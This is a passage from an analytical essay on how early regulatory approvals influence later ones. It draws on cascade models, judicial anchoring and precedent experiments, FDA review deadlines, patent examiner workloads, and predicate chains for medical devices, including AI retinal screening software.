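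Some theorists are more open to early approval. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with experimentation*, modelled a product that people test before its introduction, continue to learn about afterwards, and withdraw if enough bad news accumulates. They conclude that any approval requirement should be lenient. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, show that when activities are costly to undo and reveal their effects only once they have begun, a regulator should sometimes promise not to reopen its decision. Companies invest more readily under such a promise, but a mistaken first approval then stays in place.

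### Followers

So far these sums leave out later applicants. Suppose nine more companies want to sell weedkillers with the same active ingredient as the first, so that all ten are harmless or all ten are harmful. If the authority approves the first, and then approves the other nine because it approved the first, before anyone knows whether they are harmful, the expected value is 10 × 12 = 120. If a year's study would settle the question, making all ten wait for it has an expected value of 540, so each copied approval gives up 42.

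The danger is also more concentrated than the average suggests, because whether each product is harmful depends on the same fact. There is a 40% chance that all ten are harmful, for a total loss of 1,200. If the products were unrelated but had the same odds, that chance would be about 1 in 10,000. An authority that assesses each application separately will miss this risk.

The alternative is to approve the first and hold the others until its results come in. If a year of full use reveals the truth, this is worth 12 + 9 × 54 = 498. When only use can reveal the harm, that is better than approving all ten now (120) or approving them all a year later with no new information (60). The first approval would even be worth making at an expected loss, because its results would inform the other nine decisions. So in this model, a first approval on thin evidence can be a good decision, but it is a mistake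 to treat that approval as evidence for the others before its results come in.

The authority may find it hard to make the followers wait. The second company will ask why it should wait when its rival did not, and under the rules on reasons and equal treatment the authority will have to answer. It could prepare by stating in the first licence that it will decide on similar products only after the first year's results. Followers also make revocation harder, since a ban would affect ten companies that have built factories. An approval that was easy enough to revoke when it was the only one may no longer meet the seven-in-eight test.

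### Predictions for real records

If authorities are in a cascade, their decisions should stop depending on their own evidence. The clearest sign would be an authority that approved a system despite problems its reviewers had found, citing approvals elsewhere.

Refusals should also spread as easily as approvals, because both work the same way in the model. Legal pressure, which comes mainly from refused applicants, should mostly spread approvals. A record in which only approvals spread would therefore suggest law or lobbying more than inference. But companies often withdraw an application before it is refused, and some authorities don't publish refusals, so the record may understate how much refusals spread.

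Cascades should break easily. The drone is 75% likely to be safe after two approvals and still 75% after two hundred, because the later decisions added no information. If someone then publishes a single unfavourable test, no more accurate than the authorities' own, the probability falls to 57%, and the next authority will refuse if its own test is also unfavourable. A run of approvals sustained by law or habit should survive such a result. The response to the first modest bad news is therefore a good test of what sustains a long run.

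The model of waiting describes what a careful authority should do, so it is more useful for judging past approvals than for predicting future ones. Such an authority would start narrowly where harm is permanent, require the first licence holder to report results, and relax its demands as good results arrive. Lower requirements after the first approval therefore don't prove that standards are eroding. But if the second and third approvals came before the first product's follow-up results, on the same evidence or less, the authority was copying its earlier decisions.

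In the cascade model, officials repeat the same decision, and in the learning model, they change the standard only when new results come in. Neither model produces a standard that loosens slightly with each applicant when there are no new results. That pattern would need another cause, such as officials comparing each product only with the last one they approved.

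## Experiments and quasi-experiments: how reviewers respond to earlier decisions and to time pressure

An official who judges each product against the last one she approved lets that earlier decision influence the next. Psychologists, economists and lawyers have tested for this kind of influence in judges, loan officers and baseball umpires, but hardly ever in licensing officials. Researchers have also measured how reviewers act when they have less time, since time pressure could make it more tempting to follow an earlier approval.

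### Irrelevant numbers

People choosing a number tend to move towards one they have just heard, an effect psychologists call anchoring. *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) found it among experienced legal professionals, who proposed a sentence for a criminal case after seeing a demand for a particular prison term. The demand came from an irrelevant source in one study. In another, participants were told it was random, and in a third they set it themselves by throwing dice. Sentences moved towards the demand in all three studies, and expertise did not reduce the effect. A fourth study suggested that this happens because a high demand makes arguments against the defendant come to mind more easily.

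*Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes a related study in which judges who considered a sentencing demand of 34 months passed sentences almost eight months longer than judges who considered a demand of 12 months, on identical facts. The demand came from a computer science student playing the prosecutor. The difference in sentences was about a third of the 22-month difference in demands.

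Licences also contain numbers, which could anchor later decisions. Suppose the drone regulator's engineers would require 2,000 hours of test flights if they didn't know about the first licence, but its 500-hour requirement moves their figure a third of the way towards 500. They require 1,500 hours from the second company. If each later team looks only at the latest licence, the next two companies have to fly 1,833 and 1,944 hours, so the first number's influence fades within a few decisions. If every team instead consults the first licence, every later company has to fly 1,500 hours. Nobody has measured how strongly a figure in a licence influences later ones, so the one-third shift is only an illustration. Anchoring seems able to preserve a first number only where officials keep going back to it or have no figure of their own. It would also preserve a strict number as well as a lax one.

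### Judges and precedent

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from an international tribunal. They randomly varied a weak precedent and the defendant's legally irrelevant personal characteristics. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges upheld the trial court differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would have the larger effect.

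That experiment involved only 31 judges. *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger version with 299 judges from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States. Each judge received a precedent that was against, for or strongly for the defendant, along with a sympathetic or unsympathetic defendant and a short, medium or long sentence as an anchor. The estimated effect of precedent was barely detectable and smaller than the effects of the defendant's character and the anchor. Common-law countries traditionally give precedent more formal authority than civil-law countries do, but *The ICTY Experiment*, the team's own account of the project, reports no difference in how much precedent influenced judges from the two groups.

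These results don't prove that precedent has no effect. With about a hundred judges for each version of the precedent, a shift of ten percentage points in outcomes could easily go undetected. The case also came from a foreign tribunal whose law most of the judges had no reason to know, and nobody was going to appeal their decisions.

In the 2016 experiment, the judges' written reasons discussed the precedent, along with other legal and policy points, although the precedent had made no detectable difference to the result. The reasons never mentioned the defendant's character. A later licence that cites the first approval at length is therefore weaker evidence of influence than it looks, since the official may have reached her view on other grounds and then cited the approval to justify it.

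Less experienced people may follow precedent more. Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, gave the same case to 91 students from elite US law schools. The students responded to the law and not to sympathy, whereas the judges had done the reverse. Licensing officials are often scientists or engineers with some legal training, and it is unclear which group they resemble. If they resemble the students, a new authority with junior staff will follow its first approvals more closely than an old one.

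Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case, some under a precise rule and some under a vaguer standard. They found at best weak evidence that the law affected the decision, or that the rule constrained judges more than the standard did. Sympathy had no detectable effect, which suggests that its large effect in the war crimes case may not carry over to other kinds of dispute.

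### Leaning against the last decision

*Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, by Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, found that people in three settings were less likely to say yes if they had just said yes, the opposite of what simple copying would produce. US asylum courts assign cases to judges at random, so the strength of one claim does little to predict the strength of the next. Judges were nevertheless up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to refuse a claim if they had granted the one before. Loan officers in India showed the same tendency in an experiment where they reviewed real past applications in random order. So did major league baseball umpires, whose calls the economists could check against the recorded position of each pitch.

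Chen and colleagues favour the gambler's fallacy as the explanation. People expect random outcomes to alternate more often than they do, so after two deserving claims in a row a judge feels that a third is unlikely. The bias against repeating a decision was stronger after longer streaks, when consecutive cases were similar or close together in time, among less experienced decision-makers, and where people had weaker incentives to be accurate. Chen and colleagues could not completely rule out a contrast effect, in which an average claim looks poor because the previous one was excellent.

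Most licensing authorities decide far fewer cases than an asylum judge, often months apart, so the gambler's fallacy probably has little influence on their early decisions. A contrast effect could matter more, because officials remember the first product in a new category. If the first file was strong, the second would look weak and officials would ask for more, whereas a weak first file would make the second look good. A series of weak files could therefore produce something like the gradual loosening that the cascade and learning models could not, but only if each approved file was weaker than the one before.

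### How a published, reasoned licence differs

These three lines of research don't fit the idea that people simply copy earlier decisions, because a number, a run of decisions and a precedent affect people differently. People who don't know the right figure use the number as a guide and drift towards it. People wrongly think a run of decisions contains information about the next case, and lean towards the opposite decision. A judge can accept the argument in a precedent, find a difference between the cases, or decide that the argument was wrong.

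According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, people in private life do not normally feel bound to decide as they did last time, unless someone has relied on the earlier decision or formed expectations because of it. Legal systems do give weight to the earlier decision, and lawyers and courts hold decision-makers to it.

A published licence combines all three, since its 500 hours can act as an anchor, its reasons as a precedent, and its verdict as the latest in a run. The experiments measure how each affects a person deciding alone, and none included a company that would quote the licence to the regulator and sue if it lost. Precedent could therefore have a strong effect in licensing despite its weak effect in the laboratory, but the strength would have to come mostly from applicants, courts and office routine.

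### Deadlines and drug safety

Routine and legal risk both matter more to an official who is short of time. The best evidence about time pressure comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had no binding review deadlines until 1992. Congress then let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more staff, and in return required it to finish nine in ten reviews on time. The limit was six months for "priority" drugs, which improve on existing treatments, and twelve months for the rest. Congress later cut the twelve-month limit to ten. The FDA could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees if it missed its targets.

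Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, studied 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 and estimated how likely a drug still under review was to be approved in each month. For priority drugs under the new system, approval was about eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth, and nearly twelve times as likely as in the eighth. Before 1992, approval had been less likely in the sixth month than in either of the others. For other drugs, the likelihood of approval peaked in month twelve while the deadline was twelve months, and in month ten after the deadline moved to ten months. That shift is hard to explain by anything except the deadline.

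The same paper then tracked 337 drugs from after 1992 once they were on sale. Drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of later receiving a black-box warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label. Their odds of withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.9 times as high. The withdrawal estimate is very uncertain, because the paper's standard errors are compatible with anything from about 1.5 to 32 times.

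Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the damage happens at the end of the review, when the FDA consults outside experts and settles the wording of the label. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff worried that deadlines left too little time for these steps. Drugs under the deadline system did go to an advisory committee less often than earlier drugs. There is weaker evidence that drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline went less often than others, since the difference was statistically significant in only one of two models.

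FDA officials have disputed the link with safety from the start. FDA economists objected after Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn first reported it in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008. The 2012 paper covered a longer period and added comparisons between closely matched drugs. The drugs from the deadline rush were not significantly safer in any of its checks. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli answered that this paper, too, left out obvious confounding factors and had several clear data errors. With corrected data and plausible controls, they found the link neither robust nor statistically significant.

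The link between approvals near the deadline and later harm could be misleading. A troublesome drug takes longer to review, so it is more likely to still be under review when the deadline arrives, and it may also be more dangerous. The 2012 paper controlled for the disease, the drug's priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same condition and the company's experience, but reviewers know much about an application that these measures miss. Withdrawals are also so rare that correcting the records of a few drugs could substantially change the estimate. I consider the rush before deadlines established and the extra harm plausible but unproven.

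Other work avoids part of this problem by using the calendar, which is unrelated to how difficult a drug is to review. In a research brief from the Cato Institute, economists studied approvals made at the end of a month or a year, when officials want to finish pending files although no law requires it. They estimated that rushed review causes between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. The estimate depends heavily on the assumptions, and officials still choose which files to finish in December. The economists proposed spreading approvals more evenly, or holding some of those from busy periods for a second review before final approval.

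### Patent examiners with half the time

The clearest evidence on reviewers' time comes from the US Patent Office. Its examiners apply vague tests, such as whether an invention would have been "obvious" to a skilled person, although a patent is not a licence to sell anything. The office gives examiners fewer hours per application each time they rise a grade. Frakes and Wasserman used this rule in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant* to compare each examiner before and after promotion. They followed about 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications that the office closed between 2002 and 2012. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so senior examiners do not simply receive the easier ones.

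| Grade | Hours per application, compound tools | Hours per application, artificial intelligence | Rise in grant rate since GS-7 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 19.7 | 45.1 | – |
| GS-9 | 17.3 | 39.5 | 3.8 |
| GS-11 | 15.3 | 35.1 | 7.7 |
| GS-12 | 13.8 | 31.6 | 11.5 |
| GS-13 | 12.0 | 27.5 | 14.8 |
| GS-13, may sign some decisions alone | 11.0 | 25.3 | 16.8 |
| GS-14 | 10.2 | 23.4 | 18.6 |

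The office granted 68% of the applications in the sample, so a rise of 18.6 points is large. The rise was still about 10 points after allowing for years of experience. Examiners with less time also searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take the longest to write. Some of the extra patents were probably weak. Among inventions whose owners also applied in Europe and Japan, where patent offices spend more on each application, those that US examiners approved after a promotion were less likely to succeed abroad.

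Promotion to the top two steps also lets an examiner sign decisions without a colleague's review, which could itself lead her to grant more applications. But grant rates were already rising at the lower steps, where a senior colleague still checked the work and the main change was the number of hours.

Whether time pressure leads to more approvals depends on who has the burden of proof. US law presumes that a patent application is valid, so an examiner who cannot find and explain a reason to refuse it must grant the patent. Where the applicant has to prove safety, as with drugs, a hurried official could refuse or ask the company for more data. Article 46 of the EU's AI Act resembles the patent system at one stage, because an emergency authorisation stands if no other member state objects in time. A short-staffed authority in another country would probably let most of these authorisations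 through.

### Whether haste makes officials rely on earlier approvals

The cascade model gives one reason to expect time pressure to increase reliance on earlier decisions. In the drone example, a second authority tosses a coin when its test, which is right 70% of the time, contradicts the first approval. If it has time only for a test that is right 60% of the time, the drone is still 61% likely to be safe after an unfavourable result, so the authority approves it. But if the first authority was just as hurried, the two results cancel out and the second authority tosses a coin again. Less time therefore increases reliance when later reviewers are more hurried than the first, as when a new kind of product gets a special team and the twentieth application gets one junior official. If everyone is equally hurried, authorities copy about as much as before, but they settle on the wrong answer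 37% of the time instead of 25%.

The patent results suggest that the effect could also run the other way. Searching takes time, and hurried examiners did less of it. They granted more patents as a result, because an earlier invention is a reason to refuse. A licensing official who is short of time may likewise miss a refusal in another country or a condition that a colleague attached to a similar product, but she will see any earlier approval that the applicant has put at the front of the file. Haste would then make her rely more on favourable decisions and less on others.

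A field experiment in Ireland supports the idea that a precedent's influence depends on how easy it is to find. Thompson, Flanagan and colleagues (2022), in *A Randomized Field Experiment on Wikipedia's Influence on Judges' Legal Reasoning*, had law students write Wikipedia articles about more than 150 Irish Supreme Court decisions and published a random half of them. Citations to the decisions with a public article rose by more than 20%. The increase came from the High Court, which has a heavier caseload than the appeal courts above it, and not from those courts. It was concentrated in citations that supported the judge's argument. This experiment comes closest to testing the link between workload and precedent, but the researchers randomised the articles and not the judges' time, so the High Court may differ for other reasons. A judge can also cite a decision that didn't change her mind.

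No published study seems to have varied reviewers' time and then measured how much they relied on an earlier approval. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, designed four pre-registered experiments on the related question of how one ruling affects the next. Their questions include whether a court that bends a formal rule in a hard case goes on to bend it in an easy one, and whether having to write reasons changes this. The experiments vary the earlier ruling and the duty to give reasons, but not the time available.

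An authority short of time may also hand some of the reading to a language model. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the war crimes appeal to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Like the students and unlike the judges, the model was strongly affected by precedent but not by sympathy. Prompts meant to make it decide more like a human judge failed. Newer models may behave differently. If they don't, an agency that uses them to draft assessments would give its first approvals more weight than its human reviewers would. The pressure to use them is greatest where staff are few, so staffing at the US body that tests AI models matters here too.

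It would not be difficult to test directly whether reviewers rely more on earlier approvals when they are short of time. Researchers could give trained reviewers the same application with a serious flaw in its safety data, allow half of them two hours and the other half two days, and show a random half of each group an earlier approval of a similar product. If time pressure increases reliance, seeing the earlier approval should raise the approval rate more in the two-hour group. Counting how many reviewers in each group mention the flaw would show whether those who approved had missed it or had seen it and followed the earlier decision anyway.

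## Statistics on medical devices cleared by comparison with earlier ones

US law usually requires officials to review a medical device mainly by comparing it with an earlier one. A first approval should therefore have more influence here than almost anywhere else. The FDA also publishes enough about its decisions for researchers to trace which earlier device each new one relied on.

### Substantial equivalence and the De Novo route

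The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Makers of most devices in the riskiest class, such as pacemakers, need premarket approval (PMA), which requires showing that the device itself is safe and effective. Most moderate-risk devices go through the cheaper 510(k) route, where the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to an earlier one, called the predicate. Both devices must have the same intended use. Their technology can differ if the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and the difference raises no new kind of safety question. A chain of these comparisons can lead back to devices sold before 28 May 1976, when Congress created the system, many of which the FDA never reviewed.

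The standard is relative, so a mediocre device can pass if its predicate was mediocre too. The performance it requires could also fall a little with each comparison. If the FDA accepted any screening test up to two percentage points less sensitive than its predicate, a chain that began with a sensitivity of 87% could fall to 77% by the sixth device, even if every official applied the standard correctly.

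A new kind of device has no predicate, so its maker can file a De Novo request. If the FDA grants it, the agency creates a new class of device and writes "special controls", conditions that every later device in the class must meet. Later applicants can then use the first device as a predicate. The FDA writes the rules for the whole class after seeing a single product, which is the situation Schauer warned about.

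### Hips and meshes

In 2010 DePuy recalled the ASR, an artificial hip in which a metal ball moves inside a metal cup. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced the ASR's predicates, then the predicates of those predicates, and found 95 different devices. Makers could claim equivalence to parts of earlier devices as well as to whole ones. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the paper concluded that the FDA had cleared a device "that was never shown to be safe and effective". In Australia, where a national registry records joint replacements, the ASR's high rate of repeat surgery became evident after nine months. The paper argues that a clinical trial might have revealed it before the device went on sale.

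Ardaugh and colleagues started with a hip implant that had failed and traced its ancestry through earlier devices. Many good hip implants may have ancestries just as long, so this case shows how a device can reach the market without a trial, but not how often such devices are harmful.

Surgeons use surgical meshes to support weak tissue, for example in hernia repair. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* reports that all surgical meshes on the US market had come through 510(k), a route on which the FDA rarely requires independent clinical evidence. A new mesh could therefore usually be cleared because it resembled an earlier device.

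Vaginal meshes are the best-known devices in this family. According to *Recent advances in pelvic floor repair*, makers of pelvic mesh relied on the ProteGen sling as a predicate. ProteGen's own predicate was Mersilene, a polyester mesh developed for hernias that nobody had tested in the pelvic floor. FDA guidance from 1999 called for tests of new meshes' tensile and burst strength, but not of their response to repeated strain. In 2001, the FDA cleared the first mesh designed specifically for pelvic organ prolapse, and companies went on to develop an estimated 100 synthetic meshes, according to *The Role of Vaginal Mesh Procedures in Pelvic Organ Prolapse Surgery*.

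Reports of injuries rose as more surgeons used the meshes. The FDA warned doctors in October 2008 but did not propose moving mesh for vaginal prolapse repair into the highest risk class until 2014, and it completed the change in 2016. Makers then had to apply for premarket approval, including for products already on sale.

The mesh case supports the claim that early approvals widen the scope of later ones, because the FDA cleared a hernia material for use in a different part of the body through comparisons with earlier devices. It is weaker evidence that any single approval was decisive, since another company could probably have cited a different mesh if the FDA had refused ProteGen.

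### Recalls

*Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* reports that 4.3% of devices cleared through 510(k) relied on a predicate that was under recall at the time. The law allows this because a predicate recalled by its maker can still be used unless the FDA removes it from the market or a court rules against it. The review also reports that devices with a recalled predicate were more likely to be recalled later, as would be expected if weak predicates lead to weak devices.

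This correlation fits the idea that new devices inherit flaws from their predicates, but there are other explanations. Companies often use their own older products as predicates, so a badly run factory could cause both recalls. Some types of device are more dangerous than others. A recall also draws attention to similar products, so doctors and companies may notice problems they would otherwise miss.

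The reason for a recall also matters, because a new device can inherit a flawed design through comparison with an earlier one but is unlikely to inherit a packaging error. *Recall Rates of Total Knee Arthroplasty Devices* describes a set of orthopaedic recalls from 2015 to 2019 in which packaging errors accounted for 33%, manufacturing errors for 24% and flawed designs for 24%. A better test would count only design recalls and compare devices of the same type and maker that relied on different predicates.

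Studies that compare the 510(k) route with premarket approval disagree about which leads to more recalls. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) followed 28,556 devices. Of the recalled devices, 97% had come through 510(k), but only because so many more devices use that route. At any given time after reaching the market, a device with premarket approval was 2.7 times as likely as a 510(k) device to be recalled, and 7.3 times as likely to have a recall in the most serious category. Among the 20 companies with the most recalls in the knee study, recalls amounted to 17.8% of 510(k) clearances and 1.6% of premarket approvals.

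The second comparison probably makes premarket approval look too good. It counts 7,789 premarket approvals for those 20 companies, almost as many as their 8,202 clearances through 510(k). Far fewer devices need premarket approval, so the 7,789 probably include approvals of changes to devices that the FDA had already approved. Dubin's figures make premarket approval look too bad, because the devices that need it are more dangerous to begin with. Neither result shows what would happen if the same device took the other route.

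The main defence of 510(k) is that it saves effort and that most devices cause no trouble. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) covers 3,194 plastic surgery devices and 45,182 others that the FDA cleared through 510(k) between 2008 and 2023, or about 3,000 a year. The FDA could not examine a large trial for each, and a new model of an ordinary surgical clamp hardly needs one. Companies recalled 6.2% of the plastic surgery devices, and only 0.3% had a recall in the most serious class.

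A low recall rate is reassuring only if someone would have noticed any harm. The scoping review cites a random sample of 1,000 devices cleared through 510(k), of which only 17.5% had any published research. Vaginal mesh had been on sale for years before the FDA first warned about it. The defence based on recall rates is therefore strongest for simple devices whose failures are quick and obvious, and weakest for implants that fail slowly.

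### AI devices and their predicates

Nearly all AI medical devices in the US reach the market through 510(k), the route that compares a new device with an earlier one. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counts 691 AI devices from 1995 to 2023, of which 668 came through 510(k), 20 through De Novo and three through premarket approval. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) puts the total at 1,357 by December 2025, and *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) puts it at more than 1,600 by September 2026. The share coming through 510(k) has barely changed. The regulatory consultancy Innolitics found that 84 of 86 AI devices used that route in the second quarter of 2026.

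*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez et al., 2025) traces the predicates of AI devices authorised in 2024. The FDA authorised 168 that year, 159 of them through 510(k). The median predicate had been on the market for 2.2 years. At that pace, a line of products passes through four or five generations in a decade, so small differences between each device and its predicate could add up quickly.

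The 2024 devices relied on 141 different main predicates. Only four of these had come through De Novo, so companies rarely compared their products with the first device of a kind. Fifty of the 141 contained no AI, and Almarie and colleagues note that this share, more than a third, is similar to the one for 2019 to 2021. A company that adds AI to an existing type of scanner software can therefore avoid having its product treated as the first of its kind. It has good reason to do so, because the median review took 151 days for 510(k) and 372 days for De Novo.

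Only 14 of the 141 predicates supported more than one new device in 2024. This is weak evidence that single approvals have little influence, because the study covered one year and would miss a predicate that supported one device in 2020 and another in 2022.

Lunde could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered prospective trial, and only three had a study of outcomes that matter to patients, such as death or readmission to hospital. Lunde attributes this shortage of evidence to the reliance on predicates, the cost of trials and weak financial incentives. The counts alone don't show how much each cause contributes.

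### IDx-DR, the first autonomous diagnostic AI

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and fewer than half of Americans with diabetes get the recommended eye exams. IDx-DR is software that examines photographs of the retina and reports whether a patient has more than mild disease, without a doctor interpreting the images. In April 2018 it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI the FDA authorised in any field of medicine.

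The company IDx tested its diagnostic software on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. Professional photographers then took more detailed images, and expert readers graded these without knowing the software's results. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, explain that the FDA advised the company on the trial's endpoints and statistics. Abràmoff was a shareholder and director of IDx.

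The targets were 85% for sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the software detects, and 82.5% for specificity, the share of people without it whom the software correctly clears. IDx-DR detected 173 of 198 people with the disease (87.4%) and cleared 556 of 621 without it (89.5%).

The targets were less strict than they look. Given the trial's size, the true sensitivity could plausibly have been as low as 81.9%, below the 85% target. The statistical test required only that the trial rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. So the first approval contained two possible minimums for sensitivity, 85% for the observed result and 75% for the lowest plausible value.

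The special controls contain neither number. According to the FDA decision reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, makers of later retinal software must:

- document the software, its hazards and its cybersecurity;
- test its accuracy under the expected conditions of use, and report confidence intervals;
- measure how results vary between users and cameras;
- provide a training programme for users and test its effect;
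- set out in advance which changes to the software could significantly affect safety;
- warn users that the result is only a screening diagnosis and that patients need follow-up care.

A later device could in principle satisfy all of these with much lower accuracy, as long as the FDA still judged it equivalent to its predicate.

### What the followers had to show

The FDA has since cleared several competitors and new versions. The table compares three of them with the original. The evidence for every device except IDx-DR combines different groups or settings, so exact comparison is impossible. EyeArt's results, for example, count eyes instead of people and come from four groups of patients.

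| | IDx-DR (2018) | EyeArt (2020) | AEYE-DS (2022), one image per eye | AEYE-DS with handheld camera (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicate | None | IDx-DR | IDx-DR | AEYE-DS (2022) |
| People | 819 analysed | 655 analysed | 462 analysed | 317 and 362 enrolled, in two studies |
| Sensitivity | 87.4% | 92.9–100% | 93.0% | 90–93% |
| Lowest plausible sensitivity | 81.9% | 74.1–87.5% | 83.3% | 77–80% |
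| Specificity | 89.5% | 85.2–92.0% | 91.4% | 89–94% |

EyeArt's trial closely resembled the IDx-DR trial. Both used ordinary clinics, the same reading centre and the same disease severity scale. According to the FDA summary published by Innolitics, EyeArt's trial began before any predicate existed, and the company had designed it to support its own De Novo request. The resemblance must therefore have come from something other than copying the first approval, perhaps from established methods in eye research or from the FDA's advice to both companies.

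The first approval made EyeArt's route easier because its maker could file a 510(k). EyeArt's clearance was also broader. The FDA cleared IDx-DR to detect more than mild disease, and cleared EyeArt to do that and to separately flag disease that threatens sight. EyeArt's clearance also covers eye clinics in addition to primary care. The FDA accepted that these additions did not change the intended use, and the trial supplied data on them.

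The trial of a later device, AEYE-DS, probably did use IDx-DR as a benchmark. It began enrolling patients in October 2020. According to the FDA document, also on Innolitics, the lowest plausible values for sensitivity and specificity had to exceed goals of 82% and 87%. IDx-DR's lowest plausible values were 81.9% and 86.9%. The new goals are the same numbers rounded, which suggests that the first device's results, rather than its targets, had become the standard.

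This made the test stricter. IDx-DR only had to rule out 75% and 77.5%, and would have narrowly failed the test that AEYE-DS faced. AEYE-DS narrowly passed, detecting 53 of 57 people with the disease. If it had missed one more, the lowest plausible sensitivity would have fallen to about 81%, below the goal. However, its trial included fewer people with the disease than the IDx-DR trial, which had 198.

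The FDA cleared the software to use either one or two images of each eye, although the two-image mode fell short of one goal. In that mode, the lowest plausible specificity was 85.2%, below the goal of 87%. The company argued that this would only send some healthy people for unnecessary eye examinations, and that the software missed even fewer sick people when it used two images.

In 2024 the FDA cleared AEYE-DS for a handheld camera by comparison with the company's own 2022 device (FDA 2024). Measured sensitivity was about the same, but the evidence from each of the two studies looks weaker because each was small and its lowest plausible sensitivity was below the 82% goal from 2022. Pooled, the two studies would probably have met that goal.

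IDx-DR's own updates needed the least new evidence. According to Innolitics, the company tested version 2.3, which the FDA cleared in 2022, by running it on data from the original trial. Sensitivity was 87.7% and specificity was 90.1%. Reusing the data is a reasonable way to check a small change, but it cannot show whether the software works as well on new patients.

Over six years, this family of devices did not show the steady decline in the earlier arithmetic example. The FDA's written demand for clinical data may be one reason. Among AI devices generally, *Benefit-Risk Reporting* found that 252 of the 305 summaries that described how the data were collected reported retrospective data, taken from existing records. The three main retinal products all had prospective trials. But software that makes a diagnosis alone is riskier than software that helps a radiologist, so the FDA might have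 demanded such trials even without the special controls.

Accuracy is also only a surrogate endpoint, like those used to approve some drugs. Patients want to keep their sight, and none of these trials followed patients to see whether screening prevented blindness. If that was a gap in the first submission, the later ones have it too. The FDA cleared the newest of the later devices, iPredict-DR, in July 2026 under the same regulation (FDA, 2026).

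### Devices built on generative AI

A large language model can answer open-ended questions, so its sensitivity and specificity for one disease would describe only a small part of what it does. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking how it should assess the risks of generative AI devices, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, healthcare providers and companies sent in hundreds of comments. The agency is trying to discuss how to regulate these devices in general before individual decisions settle the question.

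In September 2026 the FDA cleared chest X-ray software derived from a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks. It is reportedly one of the first products of its kind (Hall, 2026, *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*). The software was cleared through 510(k), so its maker could rely on comparison with an older device even though the underlying technology was new. It finds abnormalities in images and does not converse with anyone.

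Software that writes text is a harder case. In November 2026, Harrison.ai announced that the FDA had given its program for drafting radiology reports a "breakthrough" designation. The designation offers closer contact with the agency and a faster review, but it does not allow the company to sell the product. When the FDA decides on a program like this, it could compare it with existing radiology software or treat it as the first of a new class. Treating it as a new class would take longer, but the agency would have to write down what every later program must show.

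The FDA may also let some products into use before either decision. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) describes an arrangement in which medical AI reaches patients before its makers prove it is safe. As in the weedkiller example, that can be sensible if use reveals harms that no trial would find, the early users are few and the companies have to report what happens. Without those limits, the products already in use would become the obvious benchmark for the next ones.

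One approach under discussion would assess a system's "competency", but Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers doubt whether the FDA has authority over devices that can do a doctor's work. If the agency did adopt such a test, a new system would probably have to demonstrate its own abilities, and its resemblance to an earlier one would count for less.

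## Drug approval: one muscular dystrophy drug and those that followed it

American drug law has no equivalent of the predicate. A company must show with its own evidence that its new drug works, even if the FDA approved a very similar one the year before. An early approval can therefore influence later ones only through the reasons officials give, the habits of reviewers and the plans of other companies. The FDA's 2016 approval of a drug for a rare muscle disease shows how strong that influence can be.

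### Substantial evidence and accelerated approval

Since 1962, US law has required "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled trials that a drug has the effect its maker claims. The FDA usually expects two trials, each with a result that would have less than a 5% chance of occurring if the drug did nothing. It can accept a single trial, especially when other evidence supports the result.

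A trial may need years to show that patients live longer or keep their strength, so in December 1992 the FDA created a faster route for serious diseases, called accelerated approval. Congress wrote it into statute in 2012. Under accelerated approval, a company can rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measure that stands in for a direct benefit to patients. Lower blood pressure, for example, can stand in for fewer strokes. The drug's effect on the surrogate must be "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit", and the company must run further trials to confirm the benefit.

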